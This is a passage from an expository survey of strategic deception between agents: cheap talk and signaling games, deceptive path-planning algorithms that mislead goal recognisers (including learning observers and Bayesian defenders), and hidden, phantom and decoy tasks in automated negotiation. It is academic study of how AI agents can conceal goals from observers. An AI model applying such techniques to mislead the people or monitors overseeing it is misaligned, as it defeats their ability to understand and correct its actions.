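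A statement that has no direct effect on the speaker's payoff can still be informative if the speaker would suffer from the listener's mistake. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, give the example of Sally, who knows whether her ability is high or low, and a company, Rayco, which must choose a job for her and considers both levels of ability equally likely. The first number in each cell is Sally's payoff and the second is Rayco's.

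| | Demanding job | Undemanding job |
|---|---|---|
| **Sally's ability is high** | 2, 1 | 0, 0 |
| **Sally's ability is low** | 0, 0 | 1, 3 |

Sally wants the job that suits her, so she tells the truth and Rayco can believe her. But if the demanding job pays better and Rayco can't easily monitor performance, a low-ability Sally would get 2 from that job instead of 0. She then claims high ability whether or not she has it, and Rayco learns nothing from the claim. Rayco expects 0.5 from giving her the demanding job and 1.5 from giving her the undemanding one, so it gives her the undemanding job even when her claim is true.

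In *Signaling Games*, Sobel (2007) states the general point that cheap talk can't change what the listener does if every type of speaker prefers the same response. Cheap talk can also fail when nobody has a reason to lie. If Rayco ignores everything Sally says, she has no reason to choose her words carefully, and if her words are random, Rayco is right to ignore them. Economists call this a babbling equilibrium, and every cheap-talk game has one. Farrell and Rabin consider it absurd for people who share a language. They think listeners start from the ordinary meaning of a statement and then ask why the speaker would want them to believe it. They add that people seem to lie less than the theory predicts, so an observer who assumes that people will lie whenever it would benefit them may be too suspicious.

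### Speakers who exaggerate a little

A speaker's interests often agree in part with the listener's. Crawford and Sobel showed in *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) that such a speaker in effect reports only a range that contains the truth.

Suppose an engineer knows the right budget $t$ for a project, and the client knows only that it is somewhere between 0 and £1 million, with every amount equally likely. The client chooses a budget $a$ and wants it to be right. The engineer wants it to be too high by $b$. In millions of pounds, their payoffs are

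$$U_{\text{client}} = -(a-t)^2, \qquad U_{\text{engineer}} = -(a-t-b)^2$$

Let $b$ be 0.1, or £100,000. If the client believed exact figures, the engineer would add £100,000 to each. If the client subtracted £100,000 to compensate, the engineer would add £200,000, and so on.

But suppose the engineer says only "small" or "large", with the dividing line at $x$. The client's best responses are the midpoints of the two ranges, $x/2$ and $(1+x)/2$. An engineer whose project lies exactly on the line must be indifferent between the two words, so the budget this engineer wants, $x+b$, must be halfway between the midpoints:

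$$x + b = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{x}{2} + \frac{1+x}{2}\right), \quad\text{which gives}\quad x = \frac{1}{2} - 2b$$

Here $x$ is 0.3, so "small" leads to a budget of £150,000 and "large" to one of £650,000. An engineer whose project needs £250,000 would like £350,000. The truthful answer, "small", gives £200,000 less than that, and the only possible lie, "large", gives £300,000 more, so the engineer tells the truth. The client's typical error (the root mean square) falls from £289,000 with no information to £176,000 with these answers.

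If $b$ is a quarter or more, the formula leaves no room for a "small" range, and the client learns nothing. With less bias, more words can carry meaning. Each range has to be $4b$ wider than the one below it, so $n$ words are possible only if $2bn(n-1) < 1$. That allows up to two words at a bias of 0.1, three at 0.05 and seven at 0.01.

An observer may therefore be right to believe an agent's vague declaration even when exact figures from the same agent would be worthless. A speaker can also credibly rank several quantities without being credible about the size of any of them, according to a result by Chakraborty and Harbaugh that Sobel describes. For example, an engineer who always wants more money for two projects might still be believable about which one needs more.

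### Announced plans

Sally can't change her ability by talking about it, but an agent can change its plan after announcing it, and being believed may give it a reason to. Farrell and Rabin apply two tests. An announcement is self-committing if the speaker would want to carry it out once the listener believed it. It is self-signalling if the speaker wants the listener to believe it only when it is true. If two friends want to eat together, "I'm off to Eatery 2" passes both tests, whereas a promise to cooperate in the Prisoner's Dilemma fails both.

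Stag Hunt and Chicken show why passing the first test may not be enough. In Stag Hunt, two hunters each choose between a stag, which they can only catch together, and a hare, which either can catch alone. With the payoffs Dafoe and colleagues use, each gets 1 if both hunt stag, a lone stag hunter gets −1.2, and a hare hunter always gets 0. A hunter should choose stag if the probability that the other will too is above 0.55. Saying "stag" can convince the other hunter that the probability is that high, because both prefer catching the stag together and someone set on hare gains nothing by lying.

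In Chicken, two drivers head towards each other. Each gets 1 if both swerve and 0 if neither does. If only one swerves, that driver gets 0.5 and the other gets 1.5. The announcement "I'm going straight" is self-committing, because a driver who expects the other to swerve does better by going straight. But the listener would prefer the roles reversed, and can make the same announcement or pretend not to have heard. A driver who plans to swerve would also make the announcement, hoping to get 1 instead of 0.5. The drivers may therefore ignore each other and crash.

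The economist Robert Aumann pointed out that a version of Stag Hunt has part of the same problem. Farrell and Rabin give these payoffs, with Artemis's first:

| | Calliope hunts stag | Calliope hunts rabbits |
|---|---|---|
| **Artemis hunts stag** | 9, 9 | 0, 8 |
| **Artemis hunts rabbits** | 8, 0 | 7, 7 |

If Artemis hunts rabbits, she gets 8 when Calliope hunts stag and 7 when Calliope competes for the rabbits. So she wants Calliope to hunt stag whatever she plans to do herself, and would announce "stag" either way. Artemis would keep her word if Calliope believed her, but Calliope learns nothing about Artemis's plan from the announcement. Calliope will risk hunting stag only if she thinks the probability that Artemis will hunt stag is above 0.875. If she put it at 0.6 before the announcement, she still does afterwards, and hunts rabbits.

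*Language and Coordination Games* (Lo, 2007) contrasts Aumann's view, that an announcement must pass both tests to guarantee coordination, with Farrell's suggestion that listeners should believe any self-committing announcement. Farrell and Rabin find Aumann's argument forceful but suspect that talking would still help the hunters a good deal. Much seems to depend on when Artemis decides. If she has made up her mind before she speaks, her words can't show which plan she chose. If she is still undecided, saying "stag" may lead her to expect Calliope to choose it, which gives her a reason to choose it too.

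*Do Actions Speak Louder Than Words?* reports experiments in which people played three simple games. Some received a message from their opponent, some saw what the opponent had done in the previous round, and some had neither. Players with either kind of information cooperated more and coordinated better than those with none. Which kind worked better depended on the game, in line with Farrell and Rabin's analysis, so an observer has no general reason to trust actions over words.

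### Costly signals

When every type of agent would say the same thing, an agent with the cooperative goal can try to do something that a rival wouldn't find worth copying. The economist Michael Spence's classic example is education. Employers can't see ability directly, but if able workers find studying easier, a qualification can be worth the effort for them and not for others.

Suppose Row's trust is worth $v_A$ to an agent with goal A and $v_B$ to an agent with goal B, and sending a signal costs them $c_A$ and $c_B$. Only A-agents send it if

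$$c_A < v_A \quad\text{and}\quad c_B > v_B$$

Suppose trust is worth 3 to A-agents and 5 to B-agents. If a signal costs A-agents 2 and B-agents 6, only A-agents will send it, so Row can be certain that a sender is an A-agent, whatever the prior was. If the signal costs everyone 4, only B-agents will send it. A high cost is therefore not enough to show that the sender is honest. A signal with the same cost for everyone can still work if honest agents gain more from being believed. For example, if trust were worth 5 to A-agents and 3 to B-agents, only A-agents would send the signal that costs 4.

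Honest agents bear the cost of this signaling. In Sobel's standard model, the amount they must spend depends on which types are possible, not on how common they are, so even a very rare impostor can force everyone else to spend. Sobel calls this feature unreasonable and suggests that when there are only two types and the worse one is rare, it may be more plausible that nobody spends anything on a signal. With a prior of 0.8, Row would cooperate anyway, so Column would waste anything it spent on a signal. Column has a reason to spend only if Row's probability would otherwise be below 0.52.

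Some evidence is impossible to fake but may prove only part of what the observer needs to know. As Sobel notes, a pianist can show that she plays at least as well as she just did, but not that she can't play better. Similarly, Column can show that it is able to work on C by producing a month of results, but those results don't rule out a plan to switch to D later.

Ordinary actions are costly signals too, and the cost difference from goal recognition measures how costly they are. On the open grid, going to (3,1) first adds six steps to a trip to B. That detour was strong evidence against B under the cost-based formula, which assumes that the agent has nothing to gain from being misread. If being mistaken for an agent heading for A is worth more than six steps, an agent heading for B has a reason to make the detour.

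## Plans made to mislead, and observers who expect them

An agent bound for B can leave a cost-based observer 98% sure that it is going to A by passing through (3,1), which makes its route 16 steps long instead of 10. If the agent had also declared A, its actions would seem to confirm the lie. Whether this is worth six extra steps depends on when the observer has to act and whether it expects the trick.

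Most research on planning to mislead assumes an observer who doesn't expect it. *Deceptive Path-Planning* (Masters and Sardina, 2017) gives the example of a convoy escorting a VIP to one of five possible destinations. An enemy is watching and will send an assassin once the destination is clear. The convoy's planner uses the enemy's method of inferring goals to calculate what the enemy will believe at every point on the map, and chooses a route accordingly.

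### Hiding the goal or showing a false one

An agent can hide its true goal ("dissimulation") or show a false one ("simulation"). Masters and Sardina take both terms from older writing on deception in war and diplomacy, and cite an experiment on each. In the first, drones scouted a ground route while under surveillance. They flew over every road that could carry military traffic, so the observer couldn't tell which one mattered. In the second, robots imitated squirrels that hoard food. When they believed a competitor was watching, they also visited empty caches, and they kept their food significantly longer than robots that did not deceive.

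A step is truthful, in their terms, if it leaves the observer giving the real goal a higher probability than any other. Every other step is deceptive, including one that leaves a tie. They measure how strongly a step shows a false goal by the lead that the most probable false goal $g$ has over the real goal $g_r$:

$$\text{simulation} = \max_{g \neq g_r} P(g \mid O) - P(g_r \mid O)$$

At (3,1) this is 0.98 − 0.02 = 0.96 for an agent bound for B. They measure hiding by entropy, the observer's uncertainty in bits. Entropy is 1 bit when the two goals are equally likely, but only 0.13 at (3,1). By this measure the detour hides very little, because the observer is confident, though wrong.

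If the observer sees the whole path, the deception has to end, because the agent eventually stops at its real goal. Masters and Sardina call the last step that is not truthful the "last deceptive point". They describe a whole path by three properties:

- Its magnitude is the strength of the deception at each step.
- Its density is one divided by the number of truthful steps.
- Its extent is how much of the journey the agent has completed at the last deceptive point, measured as the optimal cost from the start to the goal minus the optimal cost still remaining.

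Extent ignores the distance the agent has walked, because otherwise an agent could score well by circling a false goal for a long time. In one example, one agent stops deceiving after 312 steps with 200 still to go, and another stops after 203 steps with 10 to go. The second agent deceived for fewer steps but got much closer to its goal before the observer found out.

### What six steps buy

On the grid with goals at (10,0) and (0,10), the observer favours B whenever the agent is farther up than it is to the right. An agent returning from (3,1) reaches a tie after two more steps, for example at (3,3), which is 10 steps from B. It deceives the observer for six steps, then walks ten while the observer correctly favours B. An agent that went straight to B would also walk ten such steps, so the detour improves neither density nor extent.

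The detour is still useful if the observer has to commit early. An enemy who must send the assassin after four steps will choose A, but one who can wait until the agent is nine steps from B will choose the right place with or without the detour.

The layout of the goals determines how far a deception can reach. Suppose the real goal costs $a$ to reach from the start, the false goal costs $b$, and going from one to the other costs $c$. Somewhere on the best route between the goals, the observer should find them equally likely. If that point is $r$ from the real goal, it is $c - r$ from the false one. Equal probabilities require equal cost differences, so

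$$r - a = (c - r) - b, \quad\text{which gives}\quad r = \frac{c + a - b}{2}$$

Every step within a distance $r$ of the real goal is truthful, whatever route the agent took to get there. If there are several false goals, the smallest $r$ applies. The table compares the two pairs of goals used so far, with the agent heading for the upper goal in each.

| | Goals at (10,0) and (0,10) | Goals at (10,4) and (4,10) |
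|---|---|---|
| Cost from the start to either goal | 10 | 14 |
| Cost between the goals | 20 | 12 |
| Radius $r$ | 10 | 6 |
| Most of the journey the agent can complete before revealing its goal | 0 | 8 |
| Extra steps needed to do so | 0 | 0 |

An agent bound for (4,10) can hide its goal for those eight steps without lengthening its route, by taking one of the shortest routes through (4,4). When the goals lie in different directions, as A and B do, each step of deception adds a step to the route.

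### Routes that stay deceptive

Masters and Sardina tested several ways to plan a deceptive route on 50 problems from computer-game maps, each with three randomly placed false goals. The simplest was to walk to a false goal first. The others headed towards a false goal until they reached a target point at a radius of about $r$ from the real goal, then turned towards the real goal. The last three columns show the percentage of paths that were deceptive at a given fraction of the way to that radius.

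| Route | Average cost | 10% of the way | 50% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest path | 215.9 | 78 | 40 | 22 |
| Through a false goal | 375.2 | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| Through the target point | 245.2 | 92 | 76 | 62 |
| Through the target point, leaning towards the false goal | 245.6 | 90 | 72 | 68 |
| Through the target point, avoiding truthful steps | 248.7 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Going through a false goal made the path 74% longer than the shortest one. A path that avoided truthful steps was only 15% longer, and it kept the recogniser wrong or undecided until the radius. This path took far longer to compute, mainly because the planner calculated the observer's probabilities as it went. On a familiar map, an agent could calculate them once in advance.

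The route through a false goal also has a flaw, because a person who sees the agent reach that goal and keep walking knows at once that it was going somewhere else. The recogniser in these tests cannot make this inference. It uses only the agent's current position, so it fails to identify the real goal until the agent comes within the radius.

Halfway to the radius, 40% of the shortest paths counted as deceptive, although the planner that produced them took no account of the observer. An observer who checked declared goals by treating every deceptive step as a sign of dishonesty would accuse many honest agents.

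### Agents that learn, and people who watch them

These methods need a map and an explicit list of destinations. *Deceptive Reinforcement Learning for Privacy-Preserving Planning* (Liu, Yang and colleagues, 2021) extended deceptive planning to agents that learn from rewards. The agent's goal is then a reward function, and the observer has to decide which of several the agent is pursuing. For each one, the agent has already learned a Q-function, which estimates how much future reward an action leads to.

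The ambiguity model considers only actions that make progress towards the real goal and chooses the one that leaves the observer most uncertain. To estimate the observer's beliefs, it adds up how far each past action fell short of the best action for each reward function. An agent that tries to keep every goal plausible can zigzag between them, so the model drops false goals that no longer make sense. The irrationality model instead gives some weight to actions that make little sense for any of the candidate goals.

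On 40 navigation maps and 10 maps from the game Pac-Man, both models made it harder for a recogniser to identify the goal. The average simulation score rose from −0.24 for an honest agent to −0.16 for the ambiguity model and about −0.01 for the more erratic version of the irrationality model. A negative score means that the recogniser rated the real goal as more likely than the false ones, so even the erratic agent did not usually lead it to a false goal. The erratic agent's routes were sometimes more than four times as long as the honest route, while the ambiguity model's routes were much shorter than the erratic agent's.

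Liu and colleagues also tested 69 people recruited online, after telling them that the agent might be trying to hide its destination. Each person saw 38 partial routes, covering 25%, 50% or 75% of the way, and judged how likely each destination was. With 25% of the route visible, people did little better than chance. The deceptive agents still misled them at 75%, although the recogniser had usually identified the goal by then.

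The participants also misread honest agents. Early in an honest route, they rated a false destination above the true one on average, but the recogniser did not. Liu and colleagues suggest that people expected the agent to be showing a false goal and so discounted the obvious answer. This is plausible, but the study had no unwarned group, and people were less accurate than the recogniser in general, so some of the error may have other causes. Participants also received $4 regardless of how well they did, so they had little to lose by guessing.

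*Receding Horizon Multi-Agent Deceptive Path Planner* (Fang, Sadler and Blum, 2026) describes a more recent planner that lets agents change their deception on the way. The agent looks only a few steps ahead, picks a move at random with lower-cost moves more likely, and then plans again. The cost combines progress towards the real goal with a reward for misleading moves, and the agent can shift the balance between them at any time. It can walk towards a decoy for 300 steps and then turn, or stay equally far from two goals until late in the journey.

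Several agents can also plan together, but the computation grows quickly with the number of agents when the quality of one agent's plan depends on what the others do. If each agent chooses among four moves at each of three steps, one agent has 64 possible plans and three agents have 262,144 combinations of plans.

Fang and colleagues measure deception partly by whether the agent's direction of travel was closer, on average, to the direction of the decoy or of the real goal. This measure requires no model of the observer, so it can be used when nobody knows how the observer reasons. For the same reason, it can't show that anyone would be fooled. Their planner still assumes an observer who only watches and expects agents to take the best route.

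### Observers that learn from being fooled

An observer who meets the same agent repeatedly may notice that it keeps ending up at B after passing through (3,1). If the observer learns to associate (3,1) with B, the deceptive route reveals the goal as reliably as an honest one.

In *Repeated Deceptive Path Planning against Learnable Observer*, Cao, Xu and colleagues (2026) set up this contest, using the example of cash trucks whose routes a gang might study. The observer was a neural network first trained on honest agents taking shortest paths. On each trip it saw 40% to 60% of the route and gave a probability for each of five destinations. It then learned the true destination and updated itself on the complete route. Each contest lasted 400 trips, and the researchers ran it 100 times.

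The ambiguity model from Liu and colleagues did well at first, because the observer had seen few deceptive routes. But the model kept using much the same routes, and the observer learned them. An agent that adjusted its behaviour after every trip also did worse over time, because it adapted to the observer it had just faced, and by the next trip that observer had learned from the encounter.

Cao and colleagues tried to correct this lag by having the agent learn at two speeds. It adjusts its behaviour after each trip, and after every second trip it also adjusts the starting point for those changes, so that later ones work better against an observer that keeps learning. Throughout the 400 trips, this agent kept the probability that the observer assigned to its true goal lower than any other method did, though its routes were slightly longer. In a second test, pirates pursued the agent by heading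 for the destination the observer rated most likely. They caught every kind of agent more often as the observer gained experience, but the rate rose most slowly for the two-speed agent.

It isn't clear that the agent succeeded by anticipating the observer. The mathematical argument for anticipation depends on a second-order term for how the agent's route changes what the observer learns, but the experiments used an approximation that ignores such terms to save computation. A simpler explanation is that the agent's routes became more varied, so the observer had no stable pattern to learn. The agent also saw the observer's probabilities after every trip, which real agents rarely could. A gang planning to rob a security company, for example, would not tell the company which destination it had predicted.

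### The trouble with a predictable trick

A sensible observer can expect deception even at a first meeting. Masters and Sardina call their own observer naive and consider this naivety reasonable for a first or only encounter. But an observer who has read about deceptive planning, or has thought about what an agent bound for B would want, will not give A a probability of 98% when an agent reaches (3,1).

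Suppose half of the agents bound for B imitate agents bound for A as far as (3,1), and the other half go straight to B. With equal priors, the probability that an agent at (3,1) is bound for A is then $1/(1 + 0.5)$, or 0.67. If all agents bound for B made the detour, the probability would be 0.5. They would mislead nobody and might as well save the six steps. But if they all went straight to B, observers would be right to trust the evidence, and the detour would again be worth making.

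To find out how much deception still works against this reasoning, one has to solve for both sides' strategies at once. *Deceptive Path Planning* (Rostobaya, Berneburg et al., 2025) does this with a Bayesian game, in which one player has private information and the other has beliefs about it. An attacker must reach one of two goals, and only the attacker knows which. Both players know the map and the prior probability of each goal. After each move, the defender receives resources in proportion to the move's length and permanently assigns them to one of the goals. The attacker tries to minimize the resources at its true goal by the time it arrives, while the defender tries to maximize them.

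If the defender knew the goal, it would put all its resources there. The attacker would take a shortest path and face resources equal to the distance, which is 14 units for both the east goal at (10,4) and the north goal at (4,10). Suppose the prior probability is 0.6 for the east goal and 0.4 for the north goal.

### Why the likelier attacker gains nothing

The defender's equilibrium strategy uses a simple record, the closest the attacker has ever been to the likelier goal. Write $c_t$ for this distance after move $t$, and $w_t$ for the length of the move. The defender funds the likelier goal with probability

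$$\frac{c_{t-1} - c_t}{w_t}$$

and funds the other goal otherwise. A road of length 2 that brings the attacker half a unit closer than ever before therefore gives a probability of one quarter. On the grid every step has length 1, so the defender funds the east goal if the step sets a new record and the north goal if it doesn't.

Multiplying each probability by the length of its move gives the expected amount that the defender puts on the east goal. The lengths cancel, and what remains is the sum of the new progress made on each move:

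$$(c_0 - c_1) + (c_1 - c_2) + \dots + (c_{T-1} - c_T) = c_0 - c_T$$

An attacker that reaches the east goal reduces its distance from 14 to 0, so the sum is 14 whatever route it takes. If it wanders north for a while, the defender wastes some units on the north goal, but the attacker still has to make all 14 units of progress toward the east goal later. Retracing its steps doesn't help, because the defender counts only moves that bring the attacker closer to a goal than it has been before. If it visits the north goal first and moves on, the defender knows its true goal from then on. An attacker with the more likely goal therefore can't do better than it would if the defender knew its goal from the start.

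An attacker bound for the north goal can still gain. Each of its first eight steps, to (4,4), brings it closer to the east goal than it has been before, so the defender puts eight units there. None of the last six steps does, so the north goal receives six units instead of 14. Six is also the radius $r$ for this pair of goals. The attacker gains nothing by going farther east, because a ninth step, to (5,4), would add a unit at the east goal but leave the attacker seven steps from the north goal.

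The attacker must choose its route carefully. If it walked straight up to (0,10) and then turned right, it would also travel 14 steps, but only the first four would bring it closer to the east goal, and it would face ten units instead of six.

The defender accepts this loss because guarding the north goal instead would be worse. Protecting the east goal gives it an average of $0.6 \times 14 + 0.4 \times 6 = 10.8$ units on the true goal. If it guarded the north goal in the same way, an attacker bound for the east goal could use the same trick, and the average would be $0.6 \times 6 + 0.4 \times 14 = 9.2$. If the defender knew the goal, it would have 14 units on it, so the attacker's secrecy lowers that average by 3.2 units, or 23%.

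On the grid with goals at (10,0) and (0,10), an attacker gains nothing by misleading a defender who follows the same rule. An attacker with the less likely goal, B, could walk three steps towards A and draw three units there. But it would then be 13 steps from B, and the defender would put 13 units on B, one for each step. If the attacker went straight to B, it would face only ten. Even an observer who expected honesty would have left ten units on B after the detour to (3,1), since ten steps of that route are plainly visible.

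### Keeping the defender in doubt

The defender's rule is part of an equilibrium only if it makes sense to follow given what the attackers do. If attackers bound for the east goal always walked right first, a step up would show that the attacker was bound for the north goal. The defender would want to fund the north goal at once, and an attacker bound for the east goal could then gain by stepping up. In equilibrium, both kinds of attacker take the same route to (4,4) and separate there, so the defender learns nothing from the first eight steps and is right to fund the likelier goal.

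Maps with obstacles can have a middle stretch where, under the rule, the defender funds each goal part of the time. A defender will do this willingly only if the two goals seem equally likely. The attackers create that balance by mixing their routes. With priors of 0.6 and 0.4, six out of ten attackers have the more likely goal. Two of those six leave for it before the middle stretch. The other four stay on the same route as the four attackers with the less likely goal, so an attacker still on that route is equally likely to have either goal. The defender's belief stays at 0.5 until the routes separate at the end of the stretch.

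An attacker with the likelier goal sometimes takes a misleading route that gains it nothing but makes the other attacker's deception possible. This is consistent with equilibrium because, under the defender's rule, the attacker loses nothing by it. The result would be less convincing if longer routes used up fuel or time that the attacker cared about. In the game, a longer route hurts the attacker only through the defences that build up at its true goal.

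### Comparison with one-sided deception

Most earlier methods optimise only one side and assume that the deceiver knows exactly how the observer draws inferences. Rostobaya and colleagues tested such methods against their own equilibrium strategies. In one 10-by-10 map with obstacles, the more likely goal was 15 steps away and had a prior probability of 0.6. They compared two defenders against the equilibrium attacker. One used the equilibrium rule. The other assumed that attackers move efficiently, as a cost-based recogniser does, and always allocated resources to the goal it thought more likely.

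| Defender | Units on the likelier goal, when it is the true one | Units on the other goal, when it is the true one | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium rule | 15 | 6 | 11.4 |
| Assumes efficient movement | 8.3 | 15 | 11.0 |

The defender that assumed efficient movement lost only 0.4 units on average, but it protected the more likely goal much less well. The attacker in this test was playing against the equilibrium rule, so an attacker who planned to exploit this weakness could probably have done more damage.

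They also generated 200 maps, each a 20-by-20 grid, at each of several obstacle densities. Against the equilibrium defender, the attacker did best with the equilibrium strategy, less well by keeping both goals plausible, and worst by heading for the false goal to exaggerate its intentions. On maps with no obstacles, the defender that assumed efficient movement made the same choices as the equilibrium defender, so it did exactly as well. With more obstacles, the attacker gained less from secrecy on average, but the gain varied more from map to map. Some obstacles force routes to separate early, while others keep them together for longer.

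Exaggeration does poorly because the attacker benefits only from what the defender does in response to a false belief, not from the belief itself. *Asymmetric-Information Resource Allocation Games* (2026) makes this distinction in a game where the defender has the secret. It describes deception as purposeful if it arises in equilibrium because it improves the deceiver's result, and contrasts this with "deception for the sake of deception", which can make the result worse. In its example, the defender randomises its first move so that the attacker assigns probabilities of 0.53 and 0.47 to the defender's two possible types. The defender then acts the same way whichever type it is, until the attacker reaches a choice between routes and has no reason to prefer any of them.

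### Where the equilibrium applies

Rostobaya and colleagues prove their result only for two goals, on any map where both can be reached from every point. With five destinations, as in the convoy example, the defender would have to decide which of several false goals to give resources to when the attacker makes no progress towards the most likely goal. They are still working on extending the result to more than two goals.

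The two players must also share a prior. The attackers' mixture depends on its exact value, though the defender's guarantee doesn't, since the sum of new progress is the same whatever the prior. If the attackers assume a prior of 0.6 but the defender's is 0.8, the defender will put the likelier goal at 0.73 in the middle stretch, instead of the 0.5 the attackers intended, and will guard it every time. If the two sides disagree about which goal is likelier, the defender may guard one goal while the attackers plan around the other.

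An attacker may also hide its abilities. In *Deception in Reach-Avoid Game with Unknown Heterogeneous Attackers Speed Information* (2026), two attackers try to reach a boundary before a single defender catches them. The defender knows their goal and sees how fast they have moved so far, but doesn't know their top speeds. An attacker can move below its top speed to make the defender guess which of the two to chase. A truthful declaration of the attacker's goal would not remove this uncertainty, because the attacker is hiding its top speed.

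The most important restriction is that the players' interests are completely opposed. Each unit that the defender assigns to the wrong goal helps the attacker, so the attacker never wants to be understood, and the defender has no reason to believe anything it says. In contrast, a driver who only wants to pass through a lane would like the other driver to know it. Two people dividing goods are somewhere in between, since both can gain if each knows what the other wants, but either may get a larger share by misstating their own preferences.

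## Declaring false goals in negotiation

Two postal workers, Ada and Ben, start every morning at the same office, each with a sack of letters to deliver. Their rounds overlap, so they can walk less by exchanging letters before they set off. Both want a deal, but each would like the other to do more of the walking. Neither can see into the other's sack, so to divide the work they have to tell each other which letters they have.

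*Negotiation and Task Sharing Among Autonomous Agents in Cooperative Domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1989) considers agents that hide some of their tasks while dividing up work. *Mechanism design for automated negotiation, its application to task oriented domains* (Zlotkin and Rosenschein, 1996) gives the fullest account of when such lies benefit the agent that tells them. The intended agents are programs that rival companies build to share telephone traffic, query databases or arrange meetings, but most of the examples involve letters.

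### Tasks, costs and deals

In this setting, an agent's goal is the set of tasks it must complete, and its declared goal is the set it announces. Both agents know the cost of any set of tasks for a single agent. Each could do its own tasks alone without interfering with the other, so a deal can only help. An agent's gain from a deal is the cost of doing its own tasks alone minus the cost of the tasks it does under the deal.

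The agents declare their lists simultaneously and then bargain as if both lists were true. Zlotkin and Rosenschein leave the offers and counter-offers open. They assume only that the agents end up with the deal that makes the product of their two gains as large as possible, a solution the mathematician John Nash proposed for bargaining in general. There are three kinds of deal:

- A pure deal divides the tasks into two fixed parts, one for each agent.
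- A mixed deal also divides the tasks into two parts, but a lottery with agreed odds decides who does which part.
- An all-or-nothing deal is a mixed deal in which one part contains every task and the other is empty.

When agents can use a lottery, they maximise the product by sharing the saving equally. If the saving is 3, for example, an equal split gives 1.5 × 1.5 = 2.25, while a split of 1 and 2 gives 1 × 2 = 2.

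### Hidden, phantom and decoy tasks

An agent can leave a real task off the list it declares, called a hidden task, or add a false one. A false task is a phantom if the agent couldn't produce it on request, and a decoy if it could. For example, a postal worker who falsely claims to have a letter for some address can create a decoy by writing a note to "Dear Resident" when asked to hand the letter over.

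In the lecture behind *Designing Conventions for Automated Negotiation* (1994), Rosenschein gives an example of hiding. The streets form a loop 8 units long. Ada has letters for two addresses, one 1 unit from the office in one direction and the other 3 units away in the opposite direction. Ben has a letter for the far side of the loop, 4 units away. Each would walk 8 units alone, and one person could deliver all three letters in 8. If both are honest and make a pure deal, they toss a coin to decide who walks the loop, so each walks 4 units on average.

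Now Ada hides the nearer letter. Her round appears to be only 6 units long, so she can't reasonably agree to walk 8. Ben therefore delivers all the declared letters, and Ada secretly walks 2 units to deliver the hidden one. Ben is no worse off than if he had worked alone, but he has lost his even chance of a free morning.

An agent can also gain by declaring a phantom letter, one that doesn't exist. Suppose Ada and Ben both have letters for a near street, which is 2 units there and back, and a far street on the other side of town, which is 4. If both are honest, they toss a coin for the near street and each saves 3 units of walking on average. Now suppose Ada claims to have another letter for an address 3 units beyond the near street. Ben won't take that side of town, because he would have to walk 8 units and could deliver all his own letters by walking 6. Ada takes it instead, walks only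 as far as the near street, and saves 4 units, while Ben saves 2. Zlotkin and Rosenschein call this a safe lie because nobody asks Ada to hand over the phantom letter and Ben can't check whether she delivered it.

Declaring a phantom task is unsafe for the liar, who would have nothing to hand over if the other agent had to deliver it. The other agent can't discover a decoy or a hidden task this way.

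Zlotkin and Rosenschein add that under some rules an agent lies by acting as if it had a false goal instead of declaring one. If Ben ignored Ada's list and judged by the pigeonholes she sorted her letters into, she could mislead him by putting an empty envelope in one. An observer who relies on goal recognition instead of declarations may therefore face the same lies in another form.

### What the lottery changes

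Both lies fail under all-or-nothing deals. In the loop example, Ada's declared cost is 6, Ben's is 8 and the joint cost is 8, so they agree on a 3/8 chance that Ada walks the loop. Otherwise, she still has to walk 2 units to deliver the hidden letter. Her average is $\frac{3}{8}\times 8 + \frac{5}{8}\times 2 = 4.25$ units, slightly more than the 4 she would walk if honest. Declaring the phantom hurts her more, because it makes her own round seem so long that she has to accept a 3/4 chance of doing everything, which cuts her gain from 3 to 1.5.

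Whether a lottery always removes the temptation depends on how costs combine. Zlotkin and Rosenschein distinguish three classes of cost function. For any sets of tasks $X$ and $Y$, costs are subadditive if

$$c(X \cup Y) \le c(X) + c(Y)$$

so that doing two sets of tasks together never costs more than doing them separately. Delivering letters is subadditive if everyone has to return to the office. If they can go straight home, it may not be. Two addresses 1 unit away in opposite directions then cost 1 each but 3 together.

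Costs are concave if extra tasks $Z$ never add more to a long list $Y$ than to a shorter list $X$ contained in it:

$$c(Y \cup Z) - c(Y) \le c(X \cup Z) - c(X)$$

Database queries have this property, since an agent that has already retrieved more records never needs more operations to answer a new question.

Costs are modular if only the tasks that the two lists share can save anything:

$$c(X \cup Y) = c(X) + c(Y) - c(X \cap Y)$$

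Sending faxes has modular costs when the only charge is for connecting to each number. Two agents who both have faxes for London save one connection by sending them together, whatever other faxes they have. All modular costs are concave, and all concave costs are subadditive.

The table gives the results for two agents. "Truth" means no lie of that kind ever benefits the liar against an honest partner. "Truth with penalty" means the liar always risks discovery, so a large enough penalty deters the lie. "Lying can pay" means the lie benefits the liar in at least one situation.

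| Costs | Deals | Hidden task | Phantom task | Decoy task |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subadditive | Pure | Lying can pay | Lying can pay | Lying can pay |
| Subadditive | Mixed | Lying can pay | Truth with penalty | Lying can pay |
| Subadditive | All-or-nothing | Truth | Truth with penalty | Lying can pay |
| Concave | Pure | Lying can pay | Lying can pay | Lying can pay |
| Concave | Mixed | Lying can pay | Truth | Truth |
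| Concave | All-or-nothing | Truth | Truth | Truth |
| Modular | Pure | Lying can pay | Truth | Truth |
| Modular | Mixed | Lying can pay | Truth | Truth |
| Modular | All-or-nothing | Truth | Truth | Truth |

If costs are concave, agents have no reason to lie under all-or-nothing deals, even if they can combine different kinds of lie. *The case of the lying postman* (1993) had already proved this for agents delivering letters on maps without loops, where costs are concave.

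Other mixed deals still reward hiding letters, even with modular costs. Suppose six streets lead out of the office, each costing 2 units there and back. Ada and Ben each have letters for five of them and share four. If both are honest, each gains 4. If Ada hides a letter for one of the shared streets, the agents may agree on a lottery that gives her a 3/4 chance of a short round that includes that street. She then delivers the hidden letter at no extra cost most of the time and gains 4.5 on average, compared with only 3.83 under an all-or-nothing deal.

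The gains from all-or-nothing deals are averages. On any given day one agent does all the work, a drawback that the table leaves out. This is tolerable for programs that meet thousands of times, but less so for two people who meet once.

Yagodnick and Rosenschein, in *Lies in Multiagent Subadditive Task Oriented Domains*, obtained the same table for more than two agents by assuming that all of them stay in one group, which they may not want to do. In one example, two agents have identical rounds that each cost 8, and a third has an unrelated round that costs 6. Splitting the savings equally gives each agent 2.67, although the third agent saves nobody any work. The first two would get 4 each by leaving the third out.

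### A decoy that pays

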